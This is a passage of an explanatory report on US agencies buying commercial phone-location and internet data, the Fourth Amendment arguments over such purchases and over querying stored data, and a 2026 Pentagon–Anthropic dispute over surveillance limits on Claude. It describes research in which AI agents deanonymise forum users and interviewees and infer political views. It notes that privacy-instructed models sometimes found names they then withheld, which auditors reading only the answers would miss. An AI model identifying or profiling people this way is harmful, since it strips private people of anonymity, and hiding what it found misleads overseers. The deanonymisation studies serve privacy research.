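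In 2019, The New York Times tried to identify people from more than 50 billion location points, collected from over 12 million phones in the United States. Using some publicly available information, its reporters began matching names to phones within minutes. They followed President Trump's movements through the phone of a member of his Secret Service detail. The example appears in a study that outside advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's 18 intelligence agencies (ODNI 2022). The advisers accepted that agencies can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining it with other data on sale.

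Phone users can make this harder by refusing to let apps use their phone's advertising identifier. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask before using it, and 96 percent of American users refused, according to EFF. In March 2026, EFF was still urging Google to switch the identifier off by default. Switching it off makes it difficult to match records from different apps, but an app with permission to see a phone's location can still collect it. A phone that returns to the same home every night is also fairly easy to recognise, even if its identifier changes.

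### Purchases by the military and the intelligence agencies

In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command had bought access to phone location data taken from consumer apps. Just Security noted that the apps in this trade included a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide and others with millions of American users. According to Wyden, lawyers for the broker X-Mode Social confirmed the same year that the company was selling data from phones in the United States to military customers through defence contractors.

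DIA described its arrangement in a memo to Wyden dated January 15, 2021. Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021) reported that DIA paid for another agency to buy the data. The seller supplied worldwide records without marking which were American. DIA sorted them on arrival and put the American ones in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from the agency's lawyers, its compliance office and its senior leadership. The five approvals mentioned above were for searches of this database.

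DIA's five searches in two and a half years suggest that it took the restriction seriously. But the restriction applied only after the agency had acquired the records, and DIA could have relaxed it without outside approval. The purchases have evidently continued. The agency's director, James Adams, told senators in March 2026 that it buys commercially available information, according to CyberInsider's *FBI confirmed it’s buying data that can be used to track people*.

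Several branches of the military have also bought access to a database of global internet traffic. Motherboard identified it in 2022 as Augury, a product of the cybersecurity company Team Cymru. Just Security wrote that the database gained more than 100 billion new records a day, some of which included people's browsing histories and the contents of their communications.

The NSA buys Americans' domestic internet metadata, which can show what sites or services a person connected to. Wyden argued that these records can be as sensitive as location data because they can reveal that someone contacted a suicide hotline or an abortion pill provider. It took him nearly three years to make the purchases public. The Defense Department told his office about them in March 2021 but refused to clear the information for release, although it was unclassified. The department relented only after he blocked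 the nomination of a new NSA director.

The NSA has had a policy against buying and using Americans' location data, but that policy may not last. In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance* (2026), a speech opposing General Joshua Rudd's nomination to lead the agency, Senator Wyden said Rudd would not commit to keeping it.

### Purchases by law enforcement and immigration agencies

Among civilian agencies, the Secret Service signed a 12-month contract worth over $600,000 with the company Babel Street in 2019, according to the ACLU. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began a pilot program the same year. Gizmodo's *Feds Used Online Advertising Data to Track the Public’s Phone Locations* dated the pilot to between 2019 and 2021. 404 Media's *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements* was based on an internal privacy document about the pilot that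 reporters obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. In the document, CBP listed both SDKs and advertising auctions as sources of its data. EFF called this the agency's first acknowledgment that some of its location data came from the auctions.

EFF said CBP, the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) also bought location data from Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy Analytics, and used it to identify immigrants whom officers later arrested. *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, by Bang and Gallagher, quotes a March 2026 letter to Anthropic and three of its rivals in which Wyden listed the Internal Revenue Service, the FBI and CBP among agencies that had bought phone location data, internet browsing data or both.

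In September 2023 an inspector general found that CBP, ICE and the Secret Service had broken privacy policies when they bought location data, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Buys Sinister Tool Built to Map Your Everyday Movements* (2025). ICE said it had stopped using such data, but two years later it started again. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* reported that ICE had bought a Penlink product that takes in billions of location points every day from hundreds of millions of phones.

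The September 2025 contract cost about $2 million, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE acquires cellphone location data and social media monitoring tools*. It covers two tools, Webloc and Tangles. Webloc lets an officer choose a place and a time, list the phones that were there, and see where else those phones have been. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods* says the system can cover a city block and then follow phones from there to their owners' homes or employers. Tangles monitors social media. It can try to identify faces in pictures, assess the sentiment of a person's posts and put accounts on a watch list.

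With Webloc, an agency could answer most of the question in the protest example without a language model. The material 404 Media obtained describes what the tool can do, but doesn't show that ICE has used it on a protest. In early March 2026, around 70 members of Congress asked for a new investigation of ICE's purchases of location data.

The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, then gave Penlink another contract, worth $2.9 million and potentially $8.3 million, which took effect on April 1, 2026. ScheerPost's *DHS Is Buying Access to Real-Time Location Data* (2026) reports that the contract covers PLX, a system that can intercept and analyse live calls, texts and internet activity. Unlike buying a broker's file, intercepting the contents of a call normally requires a court order, whoever makes the equipment, so the contract alone does not show that the department is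 listening to anyone without one.

On March 18, 2026, Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel declined and said under oath that the bureau does "purchase commercially available information" in ways consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (FedScoop, 2026).

The Washington Times (2026) took this as an admission that the FBI buys location data gathered through online advertising, and as a reversal of what Patel's predecessor, Christopher Wray, told Congress in 2023. That is the natural reading, though Patel's phrase was broader and did not mention location. Wray's statement could also have been true when he made it, if the FBI resumed the purchases later. The act Patel cited includes the Stored Communications Act, which generally does not cover data brokers.

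### The argument that buying is not a search

DIA's 2021 memo remains the clearest official statement of the legal case for these purchases. Wyden had asked the agency whether it bought location data from phone apps, and whether it thought *Carpenter* applied only to data obtained "through compulsory legal process". DIA answered yes to both questions, according to Major Steven Szymanski of the US Army. The agency wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes, in a sentence CyberScoop reproduced.

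The main argument is that buying data involves no compulsion, because a broker can refuse an agency's offer. Courts have also long allowed the police to use evidence that a private person found and volunteered, provided the police did not prompt that person to do so. On this view, paying for the evidence makes no constitutional difference.

DIA also reasoned that *Carpenter* was about law enforcement and did not restrict intelligence agencies, as Szymanski explained. The FBI could not easily use that argument in a criminal investigation, nor could ICE when looking for someone to arrest. An internal ICE legal analysis nevertheless concluded that officers can search Penlink's location data without a warrant, according to 404 Media.

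ODNI's advisers took no position on whether DIA was right, but they suggested four theories that might support it. The first is that some purchased data, such as topographical maps, affects nobody's privacy, which is true but irrelevant to phone records. The second is that some data falls outside *Carpenter* and remains under the older third-party doctrine. The third is that intelligence work counts as a "special need", for which courts relax the ordinary warrant rule. The fourth, and most ambitious, is that the company and the customer both have an interest in the records, so the company can consent to sell them on its own.

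This last theory comes from cases about shared homes. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court let police rely on the consent of a woman who shared a bedroom with the suspect. The advisers thought the rule would apply at least where the other person was not there to object. A phone user who has never heard of the broker has no opportunity to object.

At the March 2026 hearing, Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the intelligence committee, defended the FBI's purchases as legitimate. A practical argument for them is that any company or foreign government can buy much of this data. The intelligence agencies told ODNI's advisers that they would be at a significant disadvantage if they could not buy it too.

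### Consent, public availability and payment

Critics such as the ACLU reply that phone users never really agreed to this, because nobody expects that carrying a phone means consenting to a government record of their every move. Consent matters constitutionally because the third-party doctrine depends on people having given up their information voluntarily.

Wyden drew support from an action the FTC brought against X-Mode in January 2024. By his account, the FTC took the position that selling sensitive location data is unlawful without informed consent. Consumers had to be told about sales to "government contractors for national security purposes" and agree to them, in addition to agreeing that an app could collect the data. After seven years of investigating the industry, Wyden knew of no company that gave such a warning, and he concluded that the whole industry was probably breaking the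 law.

That conclusion may be right about the sellers, but it does not settle whether agencies may buy the data. The FTC enforces consumer law against companies, and a company can mislead its customers without making the government's purchase a search. The seller's breach could still cause trouble for an intelligence agency, because under ODNI guidance from 2011, information must be lawfully obtained. The guidance gives the example of a hacker who posts instructions for breaking into a bank's network, which does not make the bank's data lawfully available. An agency that knew its supplier had collected data illegally would have to explain why its case was different.

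The government's best response on consent is that apps are optional. The protester could have refused to give the weather app her location, whereas Carpenter could not avoid creating tower records. *Chatrie* has since weakened this argument. The argument is also stronger for the SDK than for the auction, where the app's own developer may not know who receives the data.

Another reply is that the data is not public in the ordinary sense. The protester cannot look up her neighbour's movements, and some of the companies that trade in such data have refused to tell Congress whom they buy from or sell to. Under the CIA's guidelines, purchased data counts as publicly available only if a private person or company could buy the same data in the same way from the same source. Data "tailored and specialized for government use" may not qualify.

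Applied honestly, the test would exclude some products and admit many others. Thousands of companies can buy advertising data, and a high price does not make it secret. Even so, being "available to buy" is quite different from the knowing exposure that the Court described in *Katz*, and the protester did not knowingly expose a year of her movements to anyone.

The objection about payment is that police need a warrant to demand a week of one suspect's location records from a phone company, yet they can pay a broker for a year of more precise records about everyone in a city. If the warrant rule exists to protect people from what such records reveal, it is strange that police can avoid it by buying them. ODNI's advisers noted the same contrast but drew no legal conclusion from it.

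Government lawyers can answer that officers have always had voluntary alternatives to a warrant. An officer who could get a warrant to search a house may instead knock and ask for consent, and this isn't regarded as evading the warrant rule. But the officer asks someone who lives there. The government's argument looks weakest here, because it depends on treating the broker's consent as the protester's. The Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room, although the clerk had a key. A broker that holds someone's location history for business reasons looks more like the clerk than like the woman in *Matlock*, who shared the room. The comparison is imperfect, since a hotel guest rents the room, while the protester never possessed the broker's file.

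The intelligence agencies have not been entirely confident either. ODNI stated in writing that they would collect persistent location data under the parts of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act that require probable cause, because *Carpenter*'s reach was uncertain. The advisers called this a "clear effort to hedge". But the policy applied only to surveillance under the act, and DIA kept buying data without a warrant.

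### What the government's own study conceded

ODNI's advisers delivered their unusually candid study in January 2022, and the public first saw it in June 2023, after pressure from Wyden and a records request by the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The advisers thought purchased data was clearly valuable. Some of the uses they described would worry few people, such as tracing hackers' servers or studying how populations move after a natural disaster. Location data can also protect Americans by helping to confirm that the target of foreign surveillance is abroad.

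The advisers also found that the agencies did not know what they were buying. A survey in early 2021 had not produced comprehensive or reliable results, so the advisers worked from samples. Baumohl (2023), in *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies’ Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform*, emphasised that the agencies could not say how much data they held, what types of data they held, or what they were doing with it. That makes it hard to accept general assurances from the same period that they were using the data properly.

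The study mainly criticized the rule that treats anything on sale as publicly available. When President Reagan signed Executive Order 12333 in 1981, the advisers wrote, people understood that the phone book and the newspaper were public, and could usually keep themselves out of both. Purchased data now covers nearly everyone, and few people can avoid it. It includes details that an agency could once have obtained, if at all, only by targeting a particular person for a reason. The advisers thought that merely calling such data public was insufficient "as a matter of policy."

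They also noticed that the duty to use the least intrusive collection technique has a perverse effect. Agencies' rules place publicly available information in the least intrusive category, so the duty encourages an agency to buy a dataset about millions of people when a demand aimed at one suspect might invade less privacy. The Defense Department's manual adds to the problem by exempting publicly available information from its rule that intelligence staff collect no more information about Americans than is reasonably necessary.

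The advisers wrote that the government "would never have been permitted to compel billions of people" to carry tracking devices, but that smartphones had produced the same result without its involvement. They warned that purchased data could aid blackmail and stalking, and noted that officials had already misused other intelligence databases to spy on romantic partners. They also gave the example of an agency that could use phone locations or advertising records to identify every person at a protest.

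The study is limited as evidence about the law because the advisers were instructed not to attempt an independent legal analysis and left out data that companies sell only to governments. They conceded that the policy was out of date, but not that the purchases were unconstitutional. They recommended that the agencies catalogue their purchases, adopt common standards for them and write more precise rules for sensitive data.

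### The 2024 framework

The agencies responded on May 8, 2024, with ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* (2024), which gave all 18 agencies until August to comply. A memorandum with the same title and nearly identical rules later replaced it. Guidance from the U.S. Space Force (2026) dates the memorandum to February 2025. Both versions cover data that companies sell only to governments, which the 2022 study had left out.

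For every purchase, an agency needs a valid mission or administrative purpose and must make reasonable efforts to find out where the data came from. It may not use the data to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race or religion, or to take adverse action against someone "based solely on" their exercise of constitutional rights. An agency that put the protesters on a list might still argue that the list was not an adverse action, or that it was not based solely on the protest because the agency was also concerned about vandalism. The framework does not require the seller to prove that anyone consented.

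Stricter rules apply to "sensitive" data. A purchase counts as sensitive if it probably contains a substantial volume of personally identifiable information about Americans, or if it contains more than a trivial amount of data on matters such as their health, politics or religion, or on activities that reveal a pattern of life or attendance at a gathering. Newspapers, public records and small samples that an agency is using to decide whether to buy the rest do not count.

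A year of location records for a whole city would almost certainly be sensitive. Before buying them, the agency would have to consider its legal authority, the privacy risks, the source of the data and whether a technique such as filtering would reduce the harm. It would then decide whether the value of the data probably outweighed the remaining risks. The agency head would have to approve the purchase or delegate the decision to a suitably senior official. In an emergency, the agency could buy the data first and do the analysis promptly afterwards.

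Once it had the data, the agency would have to decide whether the existing protections were adequate. If it thought more were necessary, it would choose at least one measure, which could come from a list in the framework. One option especially relevant to the protest example requires written justification and a senior official's approval before anyone runs a search likely to return information about a large number of Americans. But the agency could choose extra training instead, in which case it would not need that approval before putting its question to the model.

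Just Security criticised the framework for not naming even location tracking as a sensitive category, and for letting agencies decide what counts as a "substantial" volume or a "pattern of life". The complaint about discretion is well founded, but the one about location is slightly overstated, at least for the later version, which treats an American's phone locations over an extended period as personally identifiable if other available information could reveal who the person is. An agency could still argue that a single afternoon outside city hall is not an extended period. A leading critic in Congress made the more basic objection that the framework does not specify which kinds of data agencies may obtain, according to CyberScoop's *Top spy official releases principles on intel agency use of info* (2024).

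Sensitive data bought for research and development is also exempt from the stricter rules if the agency notifies ODNI first, a review board oversees the work and nobody uses the data for anything else. The exemption might cover some training of AI models, which the 2022 study mentioned as one possible use of purchased data.

The framework improved disclosure. Agencies must document their sensitive purchases and report them to ODNI every year, and ODNI must publish a report every two years. The first report, published in September 2026, included statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy and some of what they spend on it. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, pointed out that federal law enforcement publishes nothing comparable and urged Congress to require it. The gap is large because the framework binds only the intelligence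 agencies. It covers the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office but not ICE or CBP, which made many of the best-documented purchases.

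## What AI can do with data an agency already holds

The rules on purchased data mostly concern what an agency buys and how it stores the data. What the agency learns also depends on its software, which has improved considerably since DIA defended its purchases in 2021.

### From matching records to reading them

Intelligence agencies were combining datasets long before large language models existed. According to Just Security, tools such as Palantir's Gotham typically worked by finding an identifier that two datasets shared. Suppose a broker's file lists a phone's advertising identifier beside an email address, and a visa application contains the same email address. The software joins the two records, linking the phone to the visa applicant's name. ICE has used another Palantir tool, FALCON-SA, to link government and commercial databases in this way and find connections its officers had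 not known about.

An analyst can check the results fairly easily by seeing which detail the records have in common. But somebody first has to sort the information into categories such as names and phone numbers, and the software doesn't link records that have nothing in common. For example, it has nothing to match in an informant's report that mentions "the nurse who runs the Tuesday meetings."

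A language model can read the report as it stands. It can pick out the job and the meetings, search thousands of posts or messages for the same details, and suggest who the nurse is. It can also guess things the nurse never mentioned, such as how she votes. An analyst can also start with a description instead of a particular person and ask which people in the collection fit it.

In the protest example, a tool like Webloc can already find the phones near city hall. The model would be more useful for searching the text an agency holds, where it might find people who helped plan the protest but stayed home that afternoon.

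### Naming people from what they write

In 2013, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues showed that four points in space and time were enough to single out 95 percent of the people in a set of mobile phone records. That method needed structured data, but identifying someone from ordinary writing took a skilled investigator many hours, so most people who posted under a pseudonym were safe unless someone was determined to find out who they were.

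Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested whether that was still true. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. In 24 of the interviews, the scientist seemed to discuss a published work. A model with web search found the work in six of those 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the works were theses, which have a single author and so identified the scientist.

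A larger study, *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), followed a month later. The researchers started with 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent to identify each person. It correctly named 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. In nearly all the others it declined to guess. The same approach identified nine of 33 scientists in the Anthropic interviews, although the researchers had to judge those matches themselves because they had no confirmed identities to check against.

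They also tried a harder task, closer to what an agency with two large databases might attempt. Their system had to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Set to answer only when confident enough to be right 99 percent of the time, it found 45 percent of the accounts. An older statistical method, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1 percent at the same accuracy.

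These figures probably overstate the danger to people who are careful about anonymity. Someone who links a forum account to a LinkedIn profile is not hiding, and may write more freely about a job or home town than a dissident would. People who write more are also easier to match. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films, the system matched 3 percent of users whose two sets of posts shared one film, but 48 percent of those whose posts shared ten or more.

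In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so that they could check matches against known identities. Of the 15 combinations of model and settings they tested, the five best each identified between 47 and 48.3 percent of the people. They also examined all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, which covered many occupations, but could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. The true figure may be higher, but the gap suggests that ordinary workers are much harder to identify than people with a public profile.

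Some of the models named between 15 and 28 percent of the people without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training, so disconnecting a model from the internet does not fully prevent identification. Two of the five best performers used models whose weights anyone can download, so an agency could run such a model on its own computers, where the developer would find it difficult to enforce any limits on surveillance.

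Telling a model to respect privacy cut the share of correct identifications from 75 to 22 percent on a sample of the interviews. But in 37 percent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across the name while searching, which an auditor who read only the answers would miss.

All three studies used text, so they do not measure how well a model could identify people from a data broker's location data. They also relied on public information. An agency could add tax, travel or immigration records, which would presumably make identification easier, though no published experiment has tested this.

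### Inferring what nobody stated

When a model identifies someone, an investigator can at least check the answer. Models can also guess at personal characteristics. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that models could infer people's location, occupation and income from what they wrote online.

Political views are the more worrying case for surveillance of protesters. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on 3,511 people who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats on Debate.org, and on about 2,000 Reddit users whom the researchers classified by their popularity in a partisan forum. The models guessed each person's party from their posts, including posts in categories other than politics.

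The researchers reported F1 scores, which penalise both wrong labels and missed people. Random guessing would score about 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. GPT-4o, the better model, scored only 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit when judging a single piece of writing. Combining its most confident guesses about each Reddit user raised the score to 0.80 on non-political posts alone, close to its 0.83 on political posts. The equivalent scores on Debate.org were 0.69 for non-political posts and 0.75 for political ones. Posts about religion revealed more than posts about sport or music, and references to Taylor Swift or Tesla could serve as clues.

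GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better. But the test was easier than real life in some ways. Everyone in it belonged to one of two parties, in nearly equal numbers, and had chosen to argue about politics online. Many people in the whole population have mixed political opinions or none, and the study does not show how often a model would wrongly assign them to a party.

An analyst could also ask a model about something much vaguer than a person's party. Just Security's examples include who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views and who is likely to attend a protest against ICE. A conventional database can't answer the first question, because no field records whether someone is un-American. A language model will usually produce an answer based on its own definition of the term, which the analyst may never see.

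None of this proves that an agency is using models on Americans in this way. Nazzaro reports in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* that Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought restrictions in US law made it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model for mass surveillance. He may be right about the Pentagon's intentions, but the law restricts the analysis of purchased data less than his comment implies.

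### What it would cost to read everyone's file

Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Nazzaro that collection used to limit surveillance, but now analysis does. A rough calculation suggests that money no longer limits analysis much.

The United States has about 260 million adults. Suppose an agency holds 10,000 tokens of text, or about 7,500 words, on each of them. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The files would total 2.6 trillion tokens. If a model cost $0.10 per million tokens, processing them all once would cost $260,000, roughly an eighth of what ICE paid for Webloc and its companion tool, Tangles.

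The price is an assumption, and an agency might want a more capable and expensive model. The bill would be $2.6 million at $1 per million tokens and $26 million at $10, still a small sum for the Pentagon. The estimate leaves out the cost of the data itself, the staff, and the model's written answers, for which AI companies usually charge more per token than for the text the model reads.

An ordinary program would also have to reduce raw location data to a list of places and times before the model read the file. A year of records, at the rate Timothy Carpenter's phone produced them, would hold about 37,000 location points, far too many to fit into 10,000 tokens.

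Investigating people one by one costs much more than reading files about them. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each Hacker News user. At that rate, investigating every adult in the country would cost between $260 million and about $1 billion. It would make more sense for an agency to have a cheap model read all the files and then investigate only the people it flagged. Whether that worked would depend on how many of the flags were wrong.

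### Why most of the flags could be wrong

If an agency is looking for 10,000 people among 250 million, a model that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else will correctly flag 9,000 people and wrongly flag about 2.5 million.

| | People the agency wants | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 249,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,000 | 2,499,900 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 247,490,100 |

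The model produces about 2.5 million false flags and 9,000 correct ones, so only about one flag in 280 is right. The agency is looking for so few people that even a low error rate among everyone else produces far more false flags than correct ones. For half the flags to be right, the model could wrongly flag no more than about one person in 28,000.

Analysts could treat each flag as a lead and check it. At five minutes per flag, this would take about a hundred analysts a full year. A second automated check with the same accuracy would leave 8,100 correct flags and about 25,000 false ones. That ratio is far better, but it depends on the two checks making unrelated mistakes, and two similar models would probably both misread the same misleading post.

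Analysts may also check flags less carefully than they should. Just Security pointed out that an analyst could expect more blame for ignoring a flag that turned out to matter than for acting on a false one. The person flagged might then face extra questioning at the border or be put on a watchlist, a decision that is nearly impossible to challenge.

Another way to reduce false flags is to let the model decline to answer. Wen and Li asked their models to rate their own confidence. For the six strongest combinations that used web search, 18 to 45 percent of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89 to 97 percent of the high-confidence suggestions. This is some evidence that a model's confidence ratings can help separate reliable answers from guesses, at least when naming people.

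Lermen and colleagues also estimated how their system would perform if only one person in 10,000 had a match to find. They concluded that it could still find at least 9 percent of the real matches, with nine out of ten of the matches it named being correct. That accuracy would require the system to wrongly name only about one in every million people who had no match. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 such people, too few to measure an error rate that low, so the estimate calls for some caution.

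Predictions about behaviour are harder to check than names. If a model flags someone as a threat and no attack follows, the model may have been wrong, or something may have changed the person's mind. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) argued that an agency can therefore never fully verify such predictions. The example above starts with the 90 percent and 1 percent figures, but an agency looking for future troublemakers would not know either number.

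### Is the analysis itself a search?

If an agency obtained all its data lawfully, the usual legal view is that it may analyse the data as it likes, because a search consists of getting information, not thinking about it. A detective does not need a warrant to reread an old case file or compare it with another. In the prosecution of Agron Hasbajrami, the government argued that it could freely query communications it had lawfully acquired, and the first judge to consider the question appeared to agree.

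This position is easy for police and courts to apply, and it fits some older decisions. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court let federal agents test a white powder that delivery company employees had found in a damaged parcel. The test was not a search because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

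A language model's analysis of a person's messages or movements can reveal illness, religion and friendships, details that mostly involve nothing illegal. Supporters of the mosaic theory argue that the person loses privacy when this analysis happens, because records that sit unread among billions of others reveal very little about anyone.

*Carpenter* gives them some support. The government had argued that the phone records did not by themselves place Carpenter at the robberies, since an investigator had to interpret them. Chief Justice Roberts answered that the Court had already rejected the idea that "inference insulates a search". But the Court was explaining why obtaining the records was a search. It did not hold that an inference could turn a lawful acquisition into a search.

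A closer precedent is *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), in which a federal appeals court considered a program that photographed most of Baltimore from aircraft. The court held that accessing the stored images was a search, because police could use them to deduce where individuals had been. The reasoning suits the protest example well, except that the police were responsible for creating the images, whereas a data broker usually creates its files for other customers as well as the government.

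### The Hasbajrami rulings

The most developed judicial argument that querying data the government already holds can be a search comes from Hasbajrami's case. Federal agents arrested Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident, at a New York airport in September 2011 as he tried to board a flight to Turkey. Prosecutors said he intended to join a terrorist group in Pakistan. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorism and received a 15-year sentence. The government disclosed only afterwards that some of its evidence derived from its collection of his emails with foreigners abroad, without a warrant, under Section 702. He withdrew his plea, lost a motion to exclude the evidence, and pleaded guilty again on condition that he could appeal.

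In 2019, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, mostly ruled for the government. It held that agents lawfully monitoring a foreigner may also collect that person's emails with an American, just as police tapping a suspect's phone may listen to whoever calls. This applied even though the government could predict that it would collect some Americans' emails.

The court took a different view of later searches of the emails. Agencies had stored them in databases that an analyst could query with a name or an email address. The court thought each query should count as "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in itself. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) set out the court's three reasons. Courts had already required fresh justification for searching some things that police lawfully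 held, most notably a phone taken from someone under arrest. Section 702 collection was so large that it looked like a dragnet. And a query let the government gather wide-ranging information about one American without any reason to suspect that person of a crime.

The judges added that much might depend on "who is querying what database". They considered an FBI agent's search of the bureau's own files close to traditional police work, but thought that searching a huge intelligence database another agency had built to monitor foreigners raised harder questions. The record was too thin to answer them, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether the queries needed a warrant.

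In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, District Judge LaShann DeArcy Hall (2025) decided that the government presumptively needs a warrant to search Americans' messages it already holds. She mainly compared the case to *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that police may take a phone during an arrest but need a warrant to look through it, because the reason for taking it does not justify reading everything on it. Similarly, she wrote, the government had lawfully acquired Hasbajrami's emails to watch foreigners, but that did not entitle it to search them later for information about him. Otherwise, law enforcement could build up a store of Americans' messages and search it "on demand without limitation".

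The government objected that it would be odd to require a warrant for messages that its analysts had already reviewed when deciding what to keep. That review was supposed to protect Americans whose messages the government had not meant to collect, and DeArcy Hall thought the government was trying to use this safeguard to justify access. She compared the argument to a claim that police may read a suspect's letters to a lawyer because a separate team of officials had already looked at them to remove privileged material.

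She then considered an exception for foreign intelligence, which some courts accept where getting a warrant would hinder urgent national security work. She agreed that the queries served national security, but they had taken place over many months and the government had not explained how applying for a warrant would have hindered that work. The evidence against Hasbajrami was still admissible, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures and could not have known in 2011 that a judge would later require a warrant.

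The ruling is the first of its kind, and other judges disagree. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FISA court held in 2024 that such queries do not require a warrant, and an unpublished opinion held that a query "is not a separate search." National security officials also argue that they often run queries at the start of an inquiry, before they could show probable cause. That is a serious practical objection, but the warrant rule normally prevents searches made before officials can show probable cause. The Second Circuit heard a second appeal on April 28, 2026 (ACLU, 2026), and had not issued a decision by early December.

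### How far the rulings reach purchased data

The rulings would help people whose data a broker has sold to an agency only if they still have a Fourth Amendment interest in the data after the sale. The Second Circuit assumed that Americans ordinarily have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their emails. The government does not accept that they have one in records an agency has bought. If the government is right, using an AI model to query those records is not a search, no matter how much the answers reveal.

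If it is wrong, the purchase itself may have required a warrant, and the protesters would hardly need a separate argument about analyzing the data. Hasbajrami's case would therefore matter most if a court allowed an agency to acquire the data for a limited reason but thought the people in it kept some privacy interest.

DIA's separate database of American location records might fit that description. Searching it for an American looks rather like the queries about Hasbajrami, since the agency bought the worldwide data to learn about other people. The comparison is weaker for ICE, which buys location data to find people inside the United States, so an officer's search for one of them serves the purpose of the purchase.

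The case against querying purchased data is stronger in one respect, because a broker's file can cover a whole city even if no one in it is under suspicion. Collection under Section 702 began with a particular foreign target and picked up an American's emails only if the American was in contact with that target. If the Section 702 database looked like a dragnet to the Second Circuit, the broker's file probably should too.

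The existing rules on searching Section 702 data depend on someone typing an American's name, email address or other identifier, which leaves a record for auditors. The queries Judge DeArcy Hall considered also used terms connected to a specific person, Hasbajrami. Just Security observed that a language model matches on meaning. An analyst could therefore ask who is organising a protest and receive the name of someone whose messages never used the word "protest", without entering any identifier.

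Read narrowly, the ruling would require a warrant to look up one protester by name but not to ask a model to find all the organisers. DeArcy Hall's reasoning suggests that the second search should require a warrant too. She compared speculative queries to the general warrants that let British officers rummage through colonists' homes, and asking a model to search everybody's messages resembles those warrants more closely than searching one man's emails does.

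## The dispute of February 2026, and what Dean and Vance said

While judges disagreed over whether analysing stored data can be a search, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a contract dispute over the same activity. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, even where the law allowed it. An agency and a company can agree on such a limit without deciding what the Fourth Amendment means. The Pentagon and Anthropic stopped agreeing on this one in the autumn of 2025.

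### The limits already in the contract

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare from the start, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), an August 27 ruling in a suit Anthropic later filed. The terms were otherwise looser than those for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 they let the department analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence.

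Anthropic could do little to enforce the restriction because it had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use and could not directly see what the department did with the model. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring tool could not block anything. If an analyst had asked the model who attended the protest outside city hall, the company would probably have found out only if someone in the government told it.

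The department did not seem to consider the terms dangerous. While they applied, it cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, took charge of the department's AI work that August and read the contracts. He told the news site Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do".

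### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department's three million personnel. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

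Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025. On surveillance, Anthropic mainly argued that AI had changed what was possible in ways existing law "was not written to address". The company also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. The same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from March 26, explained the worry that the model could accidentally break civil liberties laws.

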